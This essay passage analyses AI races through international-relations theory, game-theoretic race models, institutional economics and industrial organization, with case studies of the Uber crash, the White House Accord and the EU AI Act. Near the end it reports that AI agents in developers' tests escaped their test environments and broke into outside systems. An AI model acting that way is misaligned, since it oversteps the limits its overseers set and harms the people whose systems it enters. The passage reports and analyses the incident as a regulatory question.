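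The article's opening example, the railways of 1914, fits less well. Van Evera lists railways among the technologies that helped defenders, who could rush troops along their own lines while invaders had to advance without rail. Jervis likewise thought that Europe before the war would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own technology. Instead, they believed that whoever moved first would win, and they acted on that belief.

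Van Evera concluded that governments often believe offense has an advantage when it doesn't, and that this false belief has the same dangerous effects as a real advantage. He thought false beliefs about the structure of power had caused more wars than the structure itself. Waltz would attribute those beliefs to the leaders, not to structure. But if governments everywhere misjudge a technology because nobody can test it properly in peacetime, the mistake is hardly peculiar to any of them. A false report that AI had made submarines easy to find could frighten a government as much as a true one, and quieter submarines would help only if that government believed they were quiet enough.

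## Game theory: structure as payoffs

Anarchy is constant, but states have both fought trade wars and signed tariff truces, and they have ended some arms races by agreement. In the 1980s, several political scientists explained this variation with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Kenneth Oye set out their approach in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). He thought cooperation depended on the payoff structure (what each player stands to gain or lose), the number of players, and the "shadow of the future" (how much the players care about dealing with each other again).

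### The same anarchy with different payoffs

Suppose two equally powerful states must each decide whether to race to build advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, because they have time to make the technology safe. If both race, each gets 1. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0. The result depends on what a state gets for racing alone.

| A state's payoff if it... | The other holds back | The other races |
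|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Races, with a large prize for racing alone** | 4 | 1 |
| **Races, with accident costs deducted from that prize** | 2 | 1 |

If a state gets 4 from racing alone, racing is better whatever the other state does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help, because neither state can bind itself to keep it, which is known as the commitment problem.

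If the expected harm from accidents cuts the payoff for racing alone to 2, a state that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because when the other state races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

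In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back has an expected payoff of 3p and racing has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), so it should hold back if p is more than one half.

Anarchy and the balance of power are the same in both games, so the games have the same structure by Waltz's definition. But restraint can last in only one of them, at least if the states choose just once.

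It also matters who suffers from an accident. Suppose racing alone would give a state a payoff of 4 without accidents, and each racer loses 2 to them while a state that holds back loses nothing. Mutual racing then gives each state −1, and holding back is better whatever the other state does. If both states instead lose 2 whenever either races, a state that holds back alone gets −2, so it would rather race and get −1. A worldwide disaster would therefore discourage racing less than one that hurt only those responsible.

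Oye warned against assuming that every conflict reflects a dilemma. Two states may both prefer an arms race to arms control, a situation he called Deadlock, and then they have no common interest for a treaty to protect. A government that expected great wealth from AI and very little danger might likewise prefer an AI race to controls, so the existence of a race does not show that the governments in it feel trapped.

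### Repetition and the number of players

Two states may hold back if they face the same choice every year, even when racing alone yields 4. Suppose each threatens to race forever once the other has cheated. Cheating then yields 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year, while restraint yields 3 every year. If a state values each year's payoff half as much as the previous year's, restraint is worth 6 in total and cheating 5. If it values each year's payoff only a fifth as much, restraint is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25. Restraint is worth more whenever this fraction is above one third.

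The threat of retaliation sustains cooperation only if the payoffs stay much the same from one round to the next. Oye thought a surprise attack often breaks this condition, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards. A decisive lead in AI would break it in the same way, since the loser could no longer punish the winner. Each state must also be able to notice cheating and get its own officials to respond. Oye suggested dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side can gain much by cheating on any one step. For AI, this might mean a series of short pauses instead of one permanent ban.

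Cooperation is harder with more players. They take longer to reach an agreement, and at least one of them is more likely to be reckless or short-sighted. It is also harder to punish only the player who cheats. If five companies agree to slow down and one cheats, the other four can respond by racing, but this hurts all five.

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, the concluding essay in the same collection, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane agreed that Oye's three factors explained a good deal, but added that perceptions are "always significant and often decisive".

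### Safety and information in race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

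Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also takes an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less caution.

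The model's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. With μ at 2 and e at 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team has a reason to cut safety if it knows it is weak and needs to compensate, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind. Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and caution sets a team back a lot, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. And when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

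Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information: restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race if the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, and keep pace with the research if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, as in the stag hunt.

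The two results are compatible because the models assume different timing. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning about a rival can tempt them to take risks but can't help them enforce a bargain. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and react. That is more realistic for AI companies that release new models every few months, so secrecy about internal models is probably more dangerous than openness about them.

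*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such races by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind took more risks. But the data did not support the predicted difference between higher and lower levels of risk, which is a reason not to assume that people will hold back as soon as accidents become more likely. Participants in an experiment, however, have much less at stake than a government.

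### How much of the prize a contest uses up

In a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe gives a benchmark for how far rational players might go in a race. It comes from research on contests in which players spend resources to win a prize. In such a contest, two players together use up half of the prize's value.

To see why, let the prize be worth V, and let the players spend x and y. Suppose each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The first player can then expect:

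V × x/(x + y) − x

If a player exerts effort x and its rival exerts y, one more unit of effort costs the player 1 and raises its expected prize by V × y/(x + y)², where V is the value of the prize. The player adds effort until the gain equals the cost. Because the players are alike, x equals y in equilibrium, and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1. Each player spends V/4, so together they spend half the value of the prize.

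For example, if the prize is worth 100 and each player spends 1, each has an even chance. But one of them could spend 9 and win 90 percent of the time. The other's best reply would be to spend 21, and they would keep responding to each other until both spent 25. Their chances would be even again, but they would have wasted 50 between them. With n players, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, or five-sixths for six companies.

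Dafoe's other benchmark is the war of attrition, in which both sides face growing losses or risks until one gives up. He reports that each player's expected loss is a third of the prize's average value to it. He mentions the assumptions that players are rational and have common knowledge of the game, but the figure also depends on others. In the standard derivation, each player knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does. The two values are independent, and every value from zero to some maximum is equally likely. The players also care only about their average gains and losses.

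Suppose the maximum is 100, so a player values the prize at 50 on average. A general result from auction theory implies that the players' combined losses equal the lower of their two values on average. That lower value averages 33.3, so each player loses about 16.7, which is a third of 50. If both instead valued the prize at exactly 100 and knew it, each would lose an average of 50, or half the prize's value, in the equilibrium where they behave alike. Their combined losses would then average the prize's full value.

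Dafoe concludes that if leaders thought winning would improve on the status quo as much as nuclear war would worsen it, they should be willing to race even at up to a 33 percent risk of nuclear war. That figure is an average, so a leader who valued the prize unusually highly would accept a higher risk. Dafoe adds that a real race could be worse than the one in the model because leaders may be overconfident, may want to win for its own sake, and may each believe that their own side is the careful one.

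*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two causes of the labs' speed. Labs compete for a prize, and each lab's speed endangers every lab while each counts only its own share of the danger. In the paper's main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. When the two causes are removed in each possible order and the results are averaged, competition for the prize explains 65 percent of that difference.

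Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the labs' response to the prize until the model matched the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparisons between policies are more useful. More labs make each one race harder, and restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them. The White House Accord provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed. Going faster is as profitable as before, so Gan's model predicts no slowdown.

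### When holding back becomes stable

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race between the United States and China is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. On their account, racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But in that case, rivals might attack the project, its builders might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. Both states should therefore prefer that neither builds superintelligence.

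Their example gives each state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Inspections could then be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back. The argument depends on both governments preferring mutual restraint to winning. A government confident of controlling its own superintelligence could prefer to win, and it would then be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

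Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must seem before a pause is in a state's interest. They assume that if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and they measure its cost against the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give two thresholds:

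- If the cost is below about 1.6 times the benefit, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable.
- If it is higher still, each state pauses even if the other races.

The wide middle range suggests that states could agree to pause long before either would pause alone. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND similarly found that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

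These models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two, and it lists the absence of private companies and smaller states among its limitations. More players would probably make a pause harder to sustain.

### Preferences and beliefs inside the payoffs

Payoffs depend on the players as well as their situation. In the worked example, the risk of an accident reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. This could mean a 10 percent chance of an accident that lowers the payoff by 20, or a 20 percent chance of one that lowers it by 10. The chance of an accident depends partly on the technology, but a government can act only on its own estimate of that chance. How much an accident lowers the payoff depends on what the government's leaders care about. Waltz excluded both the beliefs and the aims of leaders from structure, so by his standard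 a payoff mixes structure with attributes of the players.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* inadvertently illustrates the problem. Readers can use its sliders to enter their own estimates, including the probability that AI leads to doom. Two readers who agree about how power is distributed between the United States and China could enter different estimates and conclude that the countries are playing different games.

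Oye called payoff structure an "intervening variable" between cooperation and its deeper causes, which included ideas and domestic politics as well as international structure. He did not claim that payoffs were structure in Waltz's sense. A recession, for example, can make a government keener on tariffs without any change in the balance of power.

Assuming that all states want the same thing is one way to limit the problem, but it does not settle what a state will do. Waltz assumed that states want at least to survive, and Katzke and Futerman borrow this assumption. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. If it put the chance that China would build at 5 percent,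 it would hold back, even though its aims and power would be the same.

David Lake and Robert Powell offer a more general answer in their edited collection, *Strategic Choice and International Relations* (1999). They divide a situation into actors, who have preferences about outcomes and beliefs about one another, and a setting, which consists of the actions and information available to them. An analyst can then change one part and hold the other constant. Suppose two governments are racing to train large models. Their aims stay the same, but new monitoring equipment lets each see whether the other is training one. If they stop racing, the change in the setting explains why. The explanation would be a change in preferences if they stopped because a leader who wanted glory had lost an election.

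This reply justifies much of the game theorists' usage. Better monitoring and a smaller range of possible actions are changes in the setting, so it is reasonable to call them structural, even though Waltz would not. But which game the states are playing also depends on their preferences, so anyone who calls a whole payoff table "structure" is including preferences, which Lake and Powell deliberately kept separate.

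### A race for an imaginary prize

The distinction matters most if leaders exaggerate what the winner of an AI race would gain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Roussel and colleagues also observe that states act on how harmful they believe losing control would be, and cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that this perceived harm is rising. Those letters and polls reflect the views of researchers and the public more than those of the few people who would decide.

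Suppose the payoff from racing alone is really 2, but the leaders of both states think it is 4 because they expect the winner to dominate the world. Each leader also knows what the other thinks. They race and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have been stable if they had known the true payoff. Waltz would attribute this race to the leaders. Under Lake and Powell's scheme, the mistake also lies with the actors, since the setting allowed a better result.

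Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test gives a different answer. If one leader learns the truth, she will prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. But she still expects her rival to race, so she races too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Changing one person's mind does not stop the race, so the race is structural by this test. If only one leader had been mistaken from the start, the race would have depended on that leader's error, because correcting it could have allowed both to hold back, provided the other leader knew about the correction.

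It also matters why the leaders believe the prize is decisive. If two unusual people share a fantasy, replacing both would probably end the race. But companies that want investment and generals who want larger budgets have reasons to tell any leader the same thing. New leaders might soon believe it too, and then changing the pressures that produce the belief would work better than replacing the leaders.

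A treaty that penalized racing could change the payoffs, but two states that have misjudged the prize may first need better information. Oye noted that governments sometimes try to change how a rival understands its own interests. In the SALT I arms talks, which began in 1969, American negotiators tried to teach Soviet negotiators the logic of mutual assured destruction. A similar effort on AI would have to convince both governments that the prize was smaller than they thought, and each would have to know that the other was convinced.

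## Institutional economics: structure as rules and norms

Game theorists usually take payoffs as given, while institutional economists try to explain them, mainly by the rules under which people deal with one another. In any country, a company that shortens its safety tests may gain a month on its rivals, but local law and custom determine whether it also risks a fine, a lawsuit or the resignation of its best engineers.

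### Rules and players

In *Institutions*, the economic historian Douglass North (1991) defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". These constraints can be formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, or informal, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. A law that requires a permit to test self-driving cars is a formal constraint, while a shared belief among researchers that companies should publish their safety tests is an informal one. Both kinds have little effect unless people enforce them, which they may do by holding themselves to a code, retaliating against anyone who breaks it, or relying on courts and public disapproval.

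North began with the game theorists' point that cooperation is hard among many players who may never meet again. Modern economies depend on dealings between strangers, which institutions make possible by raising the rewards for cooperating or the penalties for cheating. In the eleventh century, for instance, Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean had to trust agents in distant ports with their goods. The merchants shared what they knew about dishonest agents and jointly refused to deal with them, so an agent who stole one cargo could lose his livelihood.

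Rules also affect which skills people acquire. North described bazaars in North Africa and the Middle East where nobody publishes prices and where weights and measures are only partly standard. Traders there prosper by knowing more than the other party, so they work on their haggling. Merchants at medieval European fairs gained from haggling too, but they could also profit by setting up merchant courts or persuading princes to protect their goods, which gradually changed the rules. North concluded that institutions provide "the incentive structure of an economy", which comes close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure.

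North's *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* describes institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". Organizations, such as companies, political parties and universities, are the players. For example, OpenAI is an organization, and the law that makes it liable for damage is an institution.

Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, objected that organizations are also institutions because they have rules of their own. North accepted that one could treat them that way, but he distinguished organizations from institutions because he wanted to explain whole economies. The same company can fit both descriptions. Uber was a player under Arizona's rules, but it also set rules for the woman who sat in its test car.

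Those who profit from existing rules tend to defend them, which helps bad rules last. Good rules are also hard to import. After independence, several Latin American countries adopted constitutions inspired by that of the United States, but one after another returned to centralized bureaucratic rule. North argued that they did so because they had inherited this way of governing from Spain, along with habits that a new constitution did not change.

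### Layers of rules

People also need rules for changing the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage shared resources, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom sorted rules into three layers. Operational rules govern daily decisions, collective-choice rules govern how people make operational rules, and constitutional rules govern who may take part in that process and how it works.

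One of Ostrom's examples was the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had fought over the best spots. They drew up a list of sites and assigned them by lot each year, and every boat moved to the next site each day. The rules for where a boat may fish on a given day are operational. The fishers made these rules through their local cooperative, and national law gave such cooperatives authority over local arrangements. They hardly needed police, because anyone whose turn it was at a good site would chase off an intruder.

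An AI company's ban on giving test models internet access would be an operational rule. A collective-choice rule would determine whether engineers can lift the ban themselves or need the board's consent, and a constitutional rule would determine whether Congress or the states may regulate the company. Ostrom expected the deeper layers to be harder to change. She also counted rules as working rules only if people knew and enforced them, regardless of what the law said.

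### When the order of voting decides the result

Rules can determine an outcome even if everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose three voters have to choose between three policies.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | A | B | C |
| **Voter 2** | B | C | A |
| **Voter 3** | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the group votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Starting with A against B, A wins the first round and C the second. If the group starts with B against C, A wins overall, and if it starts with A against C, B does.

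The order still matters if the voters look ahead, but its effect is different. When A faces B first, voter 1 can see that if A wins, it will then lose to C, her last choice. She votes for B instead, and B wins both rounds.

Without fixed rules, a majority could overturn any decision the group made. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that real legislatures still make lasting decisions because rules limit who may propose a change and which changes can come to a vote. Suppose A is the current law and only voter 1 may propose an alternative. She will not propose one, so A survives even though voters 2 and 3 both prefer C. Shepsle called this kind of result a "structure-induced equilibrium".

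"Structure" here means only the rules of procedure. This definition avoids a problem with payoff tables, which mix the players' situation with their preferences.

William Riker, another political scientist, doubted that rules could settle matters for long. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he argued that people who keep losing under a set of rules will try to change them. In the example, choosing an order of voting amounts to choosing A, B or C, so the voters' circular disagreement about policies will carry over to the order. Shepsle later answered that rules outlast ordinary decisions because changing them takes effort and nobody can be sure which future votes a new rule will help them win. On that view, Riker was right that rules are open to challenge, but they can still shape decisions for decades before anyone changes them.

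### Rules or equilibria

Some economists define an institution as an equilibrium, in the game-theoretic sense, rather than as a rule. They reason that a law against bribery works only if officials enforce it, and that the officials need a reason to do so, as do the people who supervise them. French drivers, for example, keep to the right mainly because oncoming drivers do. Avner Greif and Christopher Kingston set out the two positions in *Institutions: Rules or Equilibria?* (2011).

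The equilibrium view explains why so many written rules have no effect, but it can make written rules look less important than they are. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967. Both arrangements were equilibria, so drivers could not have known from their incentives alone when to switch. They knew because a new law set the date.

The equilibrium view creates another problem for anyone who wants to call institutions structural. If an institution consists partly of what people do, it cannot fully explain why they do it. Waltz kept the actions of states out of his definition of structure to avoid the same circularity.

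### Institutions between states

Waltz also excluded institutions from his definition of structure, writing in his 1979 book that structure is "not a collection of political institutions" but their arrangement. He counts a prime minister's dependence on Parliament as domestic structure because it is a relation between two offices. A treaty on AI would leave states as formal equals with no authority above them, so by his definition it would not count as international structure.

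Robert Keohane accepted that states live under anarchy and pursue their own interests, but he thought institutions could still change what they do. *After Hegemony* (1984) is about international regimes, which are the principles, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow in a particular area, such as trade. Regimes give governments information about one another, make each new agreement easier to reach and make a reputation for cheating more damaging. They are also easier to keep than to create, so the regimes that the United States set up after 1945 could outlast its dominance. The absence of a world government was one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main worries about AI. If Keohane is right, inspections or a shared system for reporting accidents might help even without one.

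John Mearsheimer replied in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have no important effect of their own. In his view, great powers set up institutions to serve their interests and ignore them when those interests change. He regarded NATO as a product of the Cold War balance of power, held together by the Soviet threat. Keohane and Lisa Martin asked in response why governments would put so much effort into institutions that made no difference.

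NATO has outlived the Soviet Union by decades, which seems to support Keohane. But Waltz (2000) argued that it survived because the United States found it useful for keeping its influence over Europe. The United Nations Security Council is harder for realists to explain, because a rule from 1945 still gives the same five countries a veto, however much their power has changed.

Alexander Wendt went further than Keohane. In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), he argued that self-help is itself an institution, not a necessary consequence of anarchy. States created it by treating one another as threats and could in principle replace it. Canada and Cuba are both weak neighbors of the United States, but American military power means something different to each because their past dealings with the United States have taught each side what to expect from the other.

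The same applies to AI. American companies let a British government institute test their most advanced models, and few people in Washington regard this as a danger. A Chinese request for equal access would be refused. A realist would object that friends can become enemies, so a careful state should prepare for the worst. But states do not prepare equally against everyone, and Wendt's account explains better than Waltz's definition which states they fear.

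### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed the fatal Uber crash of 2018 to career pressure inside the company and market pressure from outside. A 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on internal emails and interviews with seven current and former employees, gives evidence of both. Uber's self-driving unit was far behind Google's Waymo. Its directors earned around $1 million a year and could lose their jobs if the new chief executive closed the unit. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to allow only one "bad experience" per ride in an upcoming demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

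The timing is suggestive, but the engineers gave a different reason in their email, which said that sudden maneuvers could cause a crash if the human operator and other drivers were not paying attention. The NTSB also stressed technical problems. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard because many of the emergencies it detected were false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions career or market pressure.

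The evidence of weak rules is much stronger. Uber banned its operators from using phones, but the ban was hardly a working rule in Ostrom's sense, because supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras in its cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the ban and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the fatal crash, who was streaming a television show.

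The unit also had no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. According to Business Insider, some employees thought this was unsafe because the remaining operator had to look away from the road to log problems.

State and federal rules did little to make up for this. Arizona did not require an application to test, so Uber did not file one. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate the ones it received. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

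The NTSB traced part of the problem to an older division of labor, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. That rule worked well enough while every car had a driver, but in a test car the computer drives and a person supervises, so it was unclear which government should check the combination. This is a flaw in what Ostrom would call the constitutional layer.

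Some imaginable rule could have prevented almost any accident, so the absence of a rule explains little by itself. A missing rule is more convincing as a cause when someone in a similar position had adopted it. California had required permits and special training for test operators since 2014, so Arizona had an example to follow. That does not prove that a permit would have saved the pedestrian. California did not require a second operator, and the NTSB knew of no thorough study of whether such state rules work. But the NTSB did list Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

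The crash is also a better example of structural risk when one considers the rules as well as the people involved. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. But Arizona did not change its requirements, and the NTSB noted in late 2019 that other developers could still test there as Uber had. Uber's changes therefore did not reduce the danger from other companies.

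### Voluntary commitments

The White House Accord of September 2026 also relies on companies to supervise themselves. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes these commitments as "morally binding". A company that breaks the Accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fixed penalty.

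Voluntary rules sometimes work. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit for self-driving tests a few months after the Uber crash, and the NTSB found that all six developers testing there had obtained one. State officials thought the companies wanted it as a stamp of approval. That approval was worth having because the state read the applications closely and sent every one back for more information. A much smaller share of developers submitted the federal assessments, which nobody evaluated.

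The Accord could follow either example, depending on who reads the audits and what happens when one finds problems. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies must hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so companies may choose their auditors before they know the standards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

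The Accord is already an institution by North's definition, though a weakly enforced one. Before calling it one, someone who thinks of institutions as equilibria would wait to see whether a company keeps its promises after a competitor has stopped keeping its own.

### Agreeing on a limit

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their plan. AI companies would agree on a limit to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise it in steps. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores mean better predictions.

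Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error and can become much more capable without getting better at predicting text.

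In North's account, long-distance trade needed standard weights and measures before merchants could make and enforce contracts. An agreement to limit AI also needs a standard way to measure what it limits, and a poor measure can do harm. For example, California requires developers of self-driving cars to report how often the system hands control back to a person or a person takes over. Critics cited by the NTSB pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the car keep driving itself when it should hand over control.

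The choice of measure also affects which company has to stop first. If two companies have equally capable models, the one that relies more on reinforcement learning would probably reach a perplexity limit later. Riker would therefore expect companies to fight over the measure as hard as over the limit, each favoring the measure that suits its own methods. Kaplan's objections could still be correct and would have to be answered on technical grounds.

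Someone must also decide when safeguards are adequate and when the limit should rise. If the companies decide together, they may violate antitrust law, which exists partly to protect customers from competitors who agree to hold back their products. The law could then deter companies from slowing down for safety.

### The research exemption in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has the penalties that the Accord lacks. The European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. But some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests, according to The Next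 Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

They rely on an exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation fits neither category well, because its developers meant to keep the test inside the laboratory but the damage happened outside it. The Commission can answer that the Act also requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks from developing them.

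The Act's drafters seem to have assumed that a model could do little harm to outsiders until its developer released it. That is reasonable for most software, but not for agents that can get onto the internet on their own. If the lawyers are right, the Act gives every developer much less reason to be careful with models it is still testing than with models it sells. New managers at one company would face the same incentives as the old ones. Lawmakers could change those incentives for all developers by extending the Act to any test that causes harm outside the laboratory.

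## Industrial organization: structure as the concentration of a market

Industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, defines the structure of a market by how many firms it has, how large they are and how hard it is for new ones to enter. These features affect how firms behave. Under the same law, a company with a dozen close rivals is more likely to lose customers by delaying a product for a month than a company with none. Waltz borrowed from industrial organization when he compared the great powers to the few large sellers in an oligopoly.

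### From structure to profits

The Harvard economist Edward Mason began to classify industries by their structure in the 1930s, and his student Joe Bain later tested the idea with data. In their approach, which became known as structure-conduct-performance, structure shapes conduct, which is what firms do about prices, research and deals with one another. Conduct shapes performance, which includes prices, profits and product quality.

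For example, if three companies sell all the cement in a region, each knows that the other two will notice a price cut and match it, so none has much reason to cut. With fifty sellers, one could cut its price and win customers before the others reacted. High profits normally attract newcomers, but a barrier such as a patent or the cost of a huge plant can keep them out. In a 1951 study of 42 American manufacturing industries, Bain found average profit rates of about 12 percent where the eight largest firms made most of the output, compared with 7 or 8 percent elsewhere.

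The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, a threshold they had set at 2,500 in 2010. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

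A standard model of oligopoly, which goes back to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, connects the index to prices. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. One more unit earns the market price P but slightly lowers the price of everything the firm already sells, so a firm with a large share has more to lose by expanding. The firm stops where the extra revenue equals c, the cost of the extra unit, which gives:

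(P − c)/P = s/ε

Here s is the firm's market share, and ε is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If ε is 2, the four firms have markups of 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the price. Their sales-weighted average markup is 15 percent, which equals the index divided by 10,000 and then by ε.

### Why concentration can mislead

The same example also shows what is wrong with blaming high profits on concentration. If the price is 100, the firms' costs per extra unit must be 80, 85, 90 and 95. The largest firm is large because it is the cheapest producer, and breaking it up might raise prices. Harold Demsetz made this objection in 1973, arguing that performance can cause structure. He found that large firms in concentrated industries earned unusually high profits while their small competitors did not. If the firms had been colluding to keep prices up, the small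 ones should have profited too.

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that even a monopolist has to keep prices low if a newcomer could enter quickly and leave again without losing money. They were thinking of markets such as airline routes, since an airline can move its planes elsewhere. Later studies found that fares fell further when a second airline started flying a route, so the threat of entry restrains prices less than an existing competitor does.

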